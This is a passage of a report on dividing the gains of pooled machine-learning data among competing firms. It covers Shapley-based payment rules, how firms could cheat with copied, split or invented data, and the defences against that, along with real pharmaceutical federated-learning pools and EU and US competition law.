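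An established firm can also keep a challenger out by choosing a less accurate model. Averaging two models cancels some of their random error, but not a bias that both share. If the established firm accepts more bias in return for less random error, a second model has less error to cancel, and the challenger may no longer earn enough to cover its entry cost. Customers then have to buy from a monopolist whose model is less accurate than one it could have built.

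If A, B and C pooled all their data and each sold the same model, the price would fall to zero under the same pricing rule, because a second copy would add nothing. Customers would get the best predictions the data allow, but none of the firms could recover its costs. The three would therefore want to sell the model through a single company, which could charge customers the model's full value.

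## Guarding against false reports, copied data and free riding

The formulas so far accept each firm's data without checking it. The contract between competing booking sites removed the reward for under-reporting, but it assumed that firms couldn't exaggerate. If they can, a formula that is fair to honest firms may pay a dishonest one extra for copied or invented data.

### Entering the same data twice

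Suppose C registers a second company and enters its 25 observations again under that name. The copy adds no information gain to a group that already has the original, so the pool is still worth 0.752. But C's combined Shapley value rises from 0.507 to 0.544, or from 67% to 72% of the total, and each weak firm's value falls from 0.122 to 0.104.

This happens because data add most when they join the pool early. Two names give C two places in the joining order, and only the earlier one matters. C now comes before both weak firms in half of the orders instead of a third. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) proves that when returns diminish, copying never lowers a firm's total payment, and that the total approaches the value of the firm's data alone as the number of copies grows. For C that limit is 0.626, or 83% of the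 pool's value. In the paper's tests on forest and image data, a copier's share of the payments rose with the number of copies.

A could copy too, and its value would rise from 0.122 to 0.146. C gains more in absolute terms (0.037 against 0.024), but A gains more proportionally (20% against 7%). If all three firms entered their data twice, the shares would return to where they started, so copying hurts only the firms that don't do it.

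C could also hide the copies inside a single dataset. If it reports 50 observations and the evaluator treats them as independent, its share rises to 77%. Under the payment rule that gave C 73% of the improvement, A would then pay 0.641 for an improvement worth at most 0.549. Using a second name under that rule would reduce what C receives from 0.770 to 0.673, because every name has to buy the model.

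An evaluator can find exact copies by comparing records, but it can't find a firm that splits its data between two names without overlap. In the example, such a split would raise C's share from 67% to 70%. The gain is larger when the parts are useful only together. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) describes two firms whose data are worthless separately and worth 1 together, so each gets a half. If one firm splits its data between two names so that all three parts are necessary, each name gets a third and that firm gets two thirds. So no rule can pay every registered name its exact Shapley value and also remove the gain from false names.

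One proposed remedy for copied data is to group nearly identical records, keep one version of each, and calculate values for the groups instead of the names that firms submit data under. In a simulation with eight firms of equal size, a firm that spread copies over extra names received 1.74 times what it would have received by reporting honestly, and grouping cut this to 0.96 times. A firm that split its data among three names received 1.60 times its honest payment, and grouping by similarity didn't reduce this gain. When the similarity test was too loose, it merged the records of unrelated firms and raised the splitting firm's payment to 1.84 times.

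A pool of companies therefore has to compare records and check who owns each member. Sim and colleagues (2026) suggest using business registration numbers, but a subsidiary has its own number.

### Rules that remove the reward for copying

Han and colleagues compare the Shapley value with three rules that give less weight to what a firm adds to small groups. The Banzhaf value is a simple average of what a firm adds to every possible group of the others. Their "Robust Shapley value" keeps the Shapley formula but reduces the weights for the smallest groups. Leave-one-out pays a firm only what the full pool would lose without it. For the three firms, the rules give these values:

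| Rule | C, honest | C, with one copy | Each weak firm, C honest | Each weak firm, C copying | Part of total paid out, all honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0.507 | 0.544 | 0.122 | 0.104 | 100% |
| Banzhaf | 0.503 | 0.503 | 0.118 | 0.090 | 98% |
| Robust Shapley | 0.403 | 0.335 | 0.089 | 0.070 | 77% |
| Leave-one-out | 0.405 | 0 | 0.059 | 0.059 | 70% |

The three alternatives give up efficiency, so part of the pool's value is left over. The remainder could cover running costs, but scaling the payments up to the full total can reward copying. With a scaled-up Banzhaf value, C would get 68% if honest and 74% with a copy, because copying leaves C's value unchanged and lowers the weak firms' values.

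These rules also assume that firms copy only their own data. Suppose an outsider obtains C's records and joins the pool with them. Under the Banzhaf value, C and the outsider get 0.252 each, so C loses half its payment to a firm that contributed nothing new. Under leave-one-out, neither gets anything. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) calls defence against such copiers an open problem for arbitrary value functions.

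That paper's own method protects against splitting. It gives each record a Shapley value and each firm the sum of its records' values, so the number of names a firm uses makes no difference. In the example all 35 observations are equally useful, so C would get 25/35, or 71%. Each weak firm would get 0.107, hardly more than the 0.104 it gets when C copies under the ordinary Shapley value. A and B would lose out under this method even if C had never meant to cheat.

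### Altered and invented data

In the example, information gain depends only on the number of observations, so A could make up 20 numbers, report 25 observations and raise its share from 16% to 44%. Sim and colleagues point out that a firm could also submit false outcomes, such as wrong house prices, without lowering its information gain, because the measure uses only the inputs. Accuracy on test cases is harder to manipulate, but a firm that knows the cases can drop any data that would lower its accuracy on them.

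Their mechanism therefore relies on the test cases described earlier, which a trusted mediator keeps secret. The firms first agree on a Bayesian model, which starts from stated beliefs about the parameters and updates them with data. The mediator updates the model with each coalition's data D<sub>S</sub> and measures how much more probable the secret test outcomes T become:

$$v(S) = \log p(T \mid D_S) - \log p(T)$$

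The mediator then calculates Shapley values from these scores. Wrong predictions lower the score, and so does too much confidence in them. If a firm submits false data, a coalition it belongs to loses on average

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[\,p(T \mid \text{true data}) \,\big\|\, p(T \mid \text{false data})\,\big] \ \ge\ 0$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the false data move the predictions. The firm's submission doesn't affect the scores of coalitions that exclude it, so the loss also lowers the firm's Shapley value.

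With many test cases, A, B and C would on average get the same values for honest data as they would under information gain. But if C reported every observation twice, its value would fall from 0.507 to 0.366 instead of rising, because the copies would make the model's predictions overconfident.

Sim and colleagues prove that honesty is the best strategy for a firm that believes the others are honest. The proof also requires that the test cases fit the agreed model and that the mediator not collude with anyone. Each firm may enter only once. If the mediator recognised a second copy of C's data and ignored the copy, C would still gain from entering under a second name, as before.

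The experiments compared honesty with five ways of cheating. In two of them, the firm that cheated had these average Shapley values:

| What the firm submitted | 20 firms, artificial data | 6 firms, images of blood cells |
|---|---|---|
| Its true data | 0.0161 | 1.160 |
| Half of its data | 0.0110 | 1.116 |
| Data with errors in the outcomes | 0.0114 | 1.122 |
| Three copies of its data | 0.0161 | 1.167 |
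| True data plus invented, mislabelled cases | −0.0058 | 1.140 |
| Data with noise in the inputs | 0.0062 | 1.153 |

Inventing cases substantially reduced a firm's reward in the first test, but copying barely reduced it, and on the blood-cell data copying earned a reward 0.6% higher than honest reporting did. The paper's caption still describes honesty as the best strategy there. Elsewhere the paper explains that the blood-cell model's starting beliefs were very uncertain, so copies helped by increasing its confidence. Copying could also increase the reward when another firm's data contained many errors, because the copies outweighed the errors. The mechanism is a better defence against invented data than against copies, so the pool should still search for duplicates.

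If the firms instead supply test cases for one another, a dishonest firm can spoil the cases it supplies. In the experiments, a firm that added made-up data lowered every firm's reward, including its own, and a competitor might accept that loss to harm its rivals.

### Taking the model without contributing

If the pool gives everyone the full model and no money changes hands, C could contribute nothing, receive a model fitted to A's and B's combined 10 observations, and add its own 25 privately. C would still benefit from all 35 observations, but the value of A's and B's models would fall from 0.752 to 0.347. Withholding data is hard to detect because a firm that contributes little may have little to contribute.

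Giving larger contributors better models doesn't stop C from hiding data either. C could hide 10 of its 25 observations, still rank as the largest contributor, receive the best model and add the hidden data afterwards. Payments work better, because under the 73% rule C would receive 0.458 instead of 0.770 if it hid those 10 observations, and its final model would be no better than if it had shared them.

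The penalty for withholding data depends on what information the pool already has. In experiments by Sim and colleagues, a firm that shared half its data lost 32% of its Shapley value in the test with 20 firms, but only 4% in the test with blood cell data. A 4% penalty may not deter a firm that saves money by withholding data or fears losing customers by sharing it.

*Incentives in Private Collaborative Machine Learning* argues that firms have a reason not to submit false data even without a truthful scoring rule, because the false data also go into the model they get back. The paper claims that a firm can't replace the false data with its real data afterward, because it receives only random samples of likely parameter values. But with a model as simple as the three firms' average, a firm with enough samples could work out the estimate and its uncertainty, then subtract its own false report.

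### Noise added for privacy

A hospital may have a good reason to alter its figures, such as protecting patients' privacy. *Incentives in Private Collaborative Machine Learning* describes a scheme in which firms share summary statistics, such as totals, instead of records. Each firm adds random noise to its statistics, so that it is hard to tell whether any particular patient's record was included, and tells the mediator how much noise it used. The mediator values the noisy statistics by how far they change the starting beliefs about the model's parameters. Noisier statistics change these beliefs less on average, so a firm that wants more privacy gets a lower Shapley value and a worse model.

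The paper tested this with three simulated firms on artificial data, California house prices and diabetes records. One firm varied its privacy setting while the other two kept theirs fixed. As it reduced the noise, its value and reward rose, until it became the most valuable member and received the full model.

Weak firms lose more from the same protection because the noise has to hide one record, and the paper's formula doesn't reduce it for a small dataset. Suppose A, B and C each add noise with a variance of 50 to the total of their observations. A's 5 observations are then worth only as much as 2.5 without noise, while C's 25 are worth about 21. A's Shapley value falls by 42% and C's by 2%, and C's share of the pool rises from 67% to 78%.

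The scheme guarantees each firm a model at least as good as one trained on its own noisy figures, but C also has its clean figures. With those, C can build a model worth 0.626 alone, while a model trained on the pooled noisy figures is worth only 0.638. A little more noise would make the pooled model worse than C's own.

The mediator also has to trust what firms say about their noise. The paper relies on contracts and on data platforms that calculate the totals directly from a firm's database.

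### Who bears the burden of the checks

Averages from small samples vary more, so an honest weak firm is more likely to look dishonest. Suppose the true averages differ between firms with a variance of 1, as in the earlier error formulas, and the pool investigates any firm whose reported average is more than 2 away from the typical one. It would investigate A 25% of the time and C 9% of the time, even if both were honest. The pool can correct this by allowing smaller firms a wider margin. A could then tell a larger lie without being investigated, but its data have less influence on the shared model.

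The secret test cases are also riskier for weak firms. Even with unlimited test cases, honest data from A alone would get a negative score about 25% of the time, compared with 15% for C. Never charging firms for a bad score would protect A, but Sim and colleagues warn that firms without data will then submit random numbers in the hope of a lucky score. Averaging scores over several rounds would be safer, because it reduces the effect of luck and invented data score below zero on average.

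Audits may cost about the same for a small firm as for a large one. Under the 73% rule, an audit that cost each firm the equivalent of 0.1 would take 61% of A's gain after payments and 11% of C's. The firms could instead share the cost of audits in proportion to their gains.

A fixed fee for each registered name has a similar bias. Under the ordinary Shapley value, a fee of 0.03 would stop A from entering twice, because A would gain only 0.024 by doing so. C would still profit, and the pool would have to charge at least 0.037 to deter it. Each honest weak firm would then pay 30% of its Shapley value to register. Checking ownership is fairer, and the check should start with C, which would gain the most from a second name.

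The experiments give little indication of how large these differences would be in practice. Burnat and Davidson gave all their simulated firms the same amount of data, and they picked the cheating methods by hand instead of working out which would be most profitable. Real firms would look for the most profitable method, and a strong firm probably has more resources for that search.

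## How existing pools between companies share the benefit

Between 2019 and 2022, ten drug companies in a project called MELLODDY trained a joint model on data that each treats as a trade secret. The data included more than 2.6 billion measurements on over 21 million molecules, according to *MELLODDY* (Heyndrickx, Mervin and colleagues, 2023).

The model is a neural network that uses a molecule's structure to predict how it will behave in laboratory tests. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) describes how the companies split the network in two. The lower layers, or trunk, turn the structure into a compact description. The top layer, or head, uses that description to predict the results of one company's own tests. The companies trained the trunk together, and each kept its head private, so the others never learned what it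 was testing for.

Every company received the same trunk, regardless of how much data it contributed. This comes closest to coarse-grained averaging, in which each firm privately adapts one shared model. It was not personalised averaging, because no company could weight one partner's data more than another's. By default every data point counted equally, so the companies with the most data shaped the trunk most. The platform could also weight the companies more evenly, but the default gave better results.

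For each test, a company could also use separate data to pick the better model from the joint ones and those it had trained alone. This nearly guarantees individual rationality for each test, at least before costs.

### What the ten companies gained

All ten companies' models improved slightly. The typical gain was 4% of the remaining distance to a perfect score for sorting molecules into active and inactive, and 2% for estimating how active they are. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a review, gives the companies' own models scores of 0.6 to 0.8 out of 1 on the first task and 0.3 to 0.4 on the second. A company that started at 0.70 on the first task would end up at about 0.71, and one that started at 0.35 on the second would end up at about 0.36.

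Some gains were larger, up to 12.5% and 4.8% according to *Paper comment* (2023), a blog post by someone who took part in the project's early discussions. The joint models could also make confident predictions about more kinds of molecule, though the post notes that most of the extra predictions were that a molecule would be inactive. Heyndrickx and colleagues found markedly higher gains for tests of safety and of how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug. Those tests are probably more alike across companies than tests on the diseases they compete to treat, so other companies' data would introduce less bias.

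The companies with less data may have gained more. Andrew Buchanan, a former principal scientist at AstraZeneca, one of the ten companies, says in Amsen (2026), *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*, "If you put a lot of data in, you didn't get much out." The error formulas predict the same pattern, with C's error falling by 14% and the weak firms' errors by half. But this is one scientist's impression, and outsiders can't check it because Oldenhof and colleagues show the ten gains only as a distribution, without company names or amounts of data. Heyndrickx and colleagues report that more data kept improving the models, but by less and less, which fits Buchanan's impression.

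The companies shared the cost with the public. The total was €18.4 million, of which the EU contributed up to €8 million, according to EU records reproduced in Opendata, web and dolomites' *MELLODDY*. All of the EU money went to the universities and technology firms that built the platform. The ten drug companies and the chip maker Nvidia received none. If these eleven companies split the remaining €10.4 million equally, each contributed just under €1 million. In this EU programme, companies make most of their contribution in kind, for example as staff time.

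A sum of €1 million per company is small in this industry. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's official report, puts the average cost of bringing one drug to market at €1.9 billion. A company would recover its €1 million if the better model saved about 0.05% of the cost of a single drug. Negotiating over which company had gained an extra percentage point could easily have cost more than that gain was worth.

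### Why the companies did not calculate Shapley values

Neither MELLODDY nor the newer pools of drug companies appear to divide their benefits with a Shapley or core formula. Oldenhof and colleagues considered the Shapley value but argue against it because it takes too much computation in many real projects and because MELLODDY's security measures hid what each company had contributed.

The companies needed those measures because an attacker could tell from a single company's update to the model, with more than 90% accuracy, whether that company had used a particular molecule, which might reveal its research plans. The companies encrypted their updates using a technique called secure aggregation, so that they could read only the sum of the updates and the central server could read neither the sum nor the individual updates.

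Computing costs alone might not have ruled out the Shapley value. In the third year, the project completed 219 training and evaluation plans on a computing budget of $1.19 million, or about $5,400 each. Running one plan for each of the 1,023 possible coalitions of ten companies would cost about $5.6 million at that price, but the actual cost would probably be lower because small coalitions have less data to process.

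Secrecy is a harder problem to solve. The Shapley formula compares the pool's model with and without each company, and an attacker could use the same comparison to trace a molecule to the missing company. Oldenhof and colleagues describe this attack as a risk whenever a company leaves during training. As a safeguard, they suggest a contract that lets companies join or leave only in groups, but this would also prevent the comparisons the formula needs.

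Later work tries to measure contributions without breaking the encryption. Each firm can still see the shared model before and after a round of training, and can add its own update to the old model or remove it from the new one. *Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) uses these models to calculate a Fair-Private score. The score averages what a firm adds to an empty pool and what it adds to all the others together, then is scaled so that the firms' scores add up to the pool's value. For the three firms' information gains, this would give C 66%, almost the same as the Shapley value's 67%. But each firm has to calculate its own score, so it could lie.

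A second score, Everybody-Else, rates each firm using only the other firms' calculations, so a firm gains nothing by lying about itself. The others can't remove its update, so they credit it with the success of groups that include it. This lowers C's share to 42%, because A and B get credit for being in the same groups as C. Even a firm without data would get some credit. In tests on medical images and ordinary photographs, both scores came closer to the Shapley ranking than leave-one-out did, but a strong firm would still have good reason to reject Everybody-Else as a basis for payment.

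Oldenhof and colleagues expected contribution scores to matter most if the companies sold the model. The official report mentions plans for a fee-based service for the rest of the industry, which would have required the companies to decide how to divide the fees.

### Free models in return for data

In September 2025 the drug maker Eli Lilly launched TuneLab, which gives selected biotech companies access to models trained on Lilly's research data. DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Lilly Launches AI Drug-Discovery Platform for Biotech Partners* reports Lilly's estimate that it cost over $1 billion to obtain the data, which cover hundreds of thousands of molecules. In return, the partners contribute training data through federated learning, on a platform that an outside company hosts. Drug Discovery News' *Eli Lilly's new AI platform could boost biotechs' productivity with a catch* adds that access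 is free, that Lilly makes no claim to partners' intellectual property, and that TuneLab started with 18 models.

About a dozen startups had joined Lilly's programme by September 11, 2025, according to Buntz (2025). By April 2026, Lilly had accepted about 50 of more than 600 applicants, Amsen reports. Benchling (2026), which makes software for biologists, announced that Lilly would extend the programme to Benchling's more than 1,300 biotech customers.

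Companies get access to the models in exchange for data, and neither side pays the other. Reports of the launch mention no scale that would give larger contributors better models. Lilly interviews applicants and assesses the rigour of their science before admitting them, partly to avoid the imbalance that Buchanan described. It admits or rejects each company rather than valuing its contribution and calculating a payment. This process is easy to run, but it leaves the decision to Lilly, the stronger firm.

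A partner with something scarce to offer may be able to negotiate its own terms. The drug-discovery company insitro has an agreement with Lilly on new models. The law firm Goodwin (2025) says that both companies and their partners, including those in TuneLab, will be able to use the models.

Critics point out that Lilly gets a lot in return. Drug Discovery News describes the platform as a way for Lilly to make its technology a standard across the sector. Lilly is open about its interest in better models, and Aliza Apple, who heads TuneLab, told Amsen that improving them is "the entire premise of the project".

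The error formulas for personalised averaging show why a strong firm might want many small partners. Suppose C, with its 25 observations, invites more and more firms that hold 5 each:

| Small firms in the pool | C's error | Each small firm's error | Each small firm's error if C leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.400 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.345 | 0.989 | 1.333 |
| 10 | 0.306 | 0.776 | 0.800 |
| 50 | 0.290 | 0.692 | 0.693 |

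With two partners, C contributes far more than it gains. With fifty, each small firm would do almost as well without C, because the other 49 small firms together are a much better guide to the typical firm than C is. If C left, the errors of the fifty would rise by 0.055 in total, while C's own would rise by 0.110, so on these figures C should pay to stay in.

The example can't show who gets the better deal from TuneLab. Lilly's data may cover far more chemistry than fifty startups could assemble, but the formula counts C as one firm among many, however much data it has. The startups would also have to find someone to organise and host a pool of their own. Still, free access is weak evidence that the terms are fair. Partners should ask how good a model they could build together without Lilly, since that model would improve with each new partner Lilly admits.

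### A pool of near-equals

The companies in the AI Structural Biology (AISB) network are closer to being equals. Its first project improved OpenFold3, a public model that predicts the shape of a protein and of a drug molecule attached to it. AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson founded the project, and Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda joined in October 2025, according to Apheris' *AISB Network Expands Federated OpenFold3 Initiative with Three New Pharma Contributors* (2025).

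The five companies trained the model further on their own protein structures in under ten weeks, without sharing those structures with one another. Apheris, the Berlin company that runs the platform, reports that the joint model beat every public model it was compared with and any model trained further on a single member's data. The network now has nine members.

This arrangement resembles the simplest rule, which is to give everyone the same model. Amsen writes that the public version of OpenFold3 is meant to improve too, so even companies that contributed nothing could benefit. According to the theory, this encourages free riding. Members may accept it because they want a model that fits the molecules they work on, which only their own kind of data can provide.

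The joint model beats anything a member could build from its own data and the public model, so the pool passes the test of individual rationality, leaving aside costs and competition. This doesn't show that the pool is stable, because the comparison covers only the five single companies and the full group. Any of the 25 possible groups of two, three or four companies might have done better without a member whose data were a poor fit. But as long as all five companies are satisfied, they have little reason to train 25 more models to find out.

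Even companies that are nearly equal can differ in how useful they are to a pool. In separate work on how the body handles drugs, Apheris found that pooling helped most when the companies' data complemented each other, and that the amount of data mattered less. A formula that paid companies by the number of records would therefore reward the wrong ones. Data can also be hard to combine. Amgen is one of five companies running FAITE, a pilot for antibodies and similar drugs. Marti Head of Amgen told Amsen that differences in experimental methods limit how well models carry over between organisations.

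Some companies would rather produce new data and publish them. Ola Engkvist of AstraZeneca, who worked on MELLODDY, suggested to Amsen that this may be better than federated learning, which is more complex. AstraZeneca has joined Ligand-AI, in which Pfizer, the Structural Genomics Consortium and others measure how proteins interact with small molecules and release the results to everyone. The members don't have to divide the benefit, but they still have to agree on who pays for the experiments. Companies have also shared existing records directly. *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models* describes eTRANSAFE, an EU project in which companies exchanged more than 10,000 drug safety studies. Safety is a natural place to start because a company gains little when a rival repeats a known failure.

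### What competition law allows

Pools of laboratory results seldom involve prices or customers. Banks and booking sites that pooled their data would run into competition law sooner.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition. It exempts those that bring technical progress or better products, provided that customers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are necessary and enough competition remains. In Asnef-Equifax (2006), the EU Court of Justice applied the article to a data pool, a Spanish register of borrowers' debts. It held that such a register doesn't in principle restrict competition if the market isn't highly concentrated, lenders can't identify one another through it, and all lenders can join on equal terms.

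The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors are strictest about exchanges of information on future prices and quantities, and they also cover exchanges through a third party or a shared algorithm. A pool that uses federated learning is therefore not exempt from competition law just because each company keeps its own raw data.

A separate EU regulation, in force until 2035, exempts joint research by competitors whose combined market share is at most 25%. One of its conditions is that every member has full access to the final results. A pool that deliberately gave A a worse model than C would probably fail this condition. It wouldn't automatically be illegal, but its members would have to justify it case by case. Payments between members fit the regulation more easily. If members exploit the results separately, they may charge each other for access to know-how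 they had before the project, as long as the price isn't so high that it blocks access.

In the US, Section 1 of the Sherman Act plays a similar role. Courts weigh the benefits of most joint research against its harms, but they condemn price fixing and dividing up customers outright. A federal law on cooperative research confirms that research ventures get the more lenient weighing test, and it limits the damages that ventures may owe if they have notified the authorities.

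American firms have lost some of the official guidance they relied on. In 2023 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew policies that had protected certain exchanges of price and cost data in health care. They required at least five contributors, with none supplying more than 25% of any figure, so a pool in which C held 71% of the data would not have qualified. In December 2024 the agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

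The distinction between past and live data, which Gafni and colleagues study as a business choice, also matters legally. In November 2025 the Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents. The settlement would bar the software from using competing landlords' private data when recommending a rent, and any private data used to train the company's models would have to be at least 12 months old. The case concerned pricing, where the danger to customers is greatest, but a pool of booking sites would also do well to separate training on past data from using live data.

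These rules matter most for the schemes designed for competitors. The equal-gain contract sets each firm's data so that market shares stay constant, and an authority could easily read that as an agreement to divide the market, even if customers got better offers. Payments for lost sales carry a similar risk, because A would have less reason to compete for C's customers if it had to compensate C for each one it won. A fixed annual fee for data would avoid that problem, and an independent mediator could calculate it without showing the firms one another's revenues. Selling the pooled model through a single company would be even riskier, because the three firms would no longer compete on its price.

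If A, B and C were the only booking sites in their market, their combined share would be far above the 25% limit, and they would need legal advice before exchanging anything. Three hospitals in different cities with the same data and the same model would face much less legal risk.
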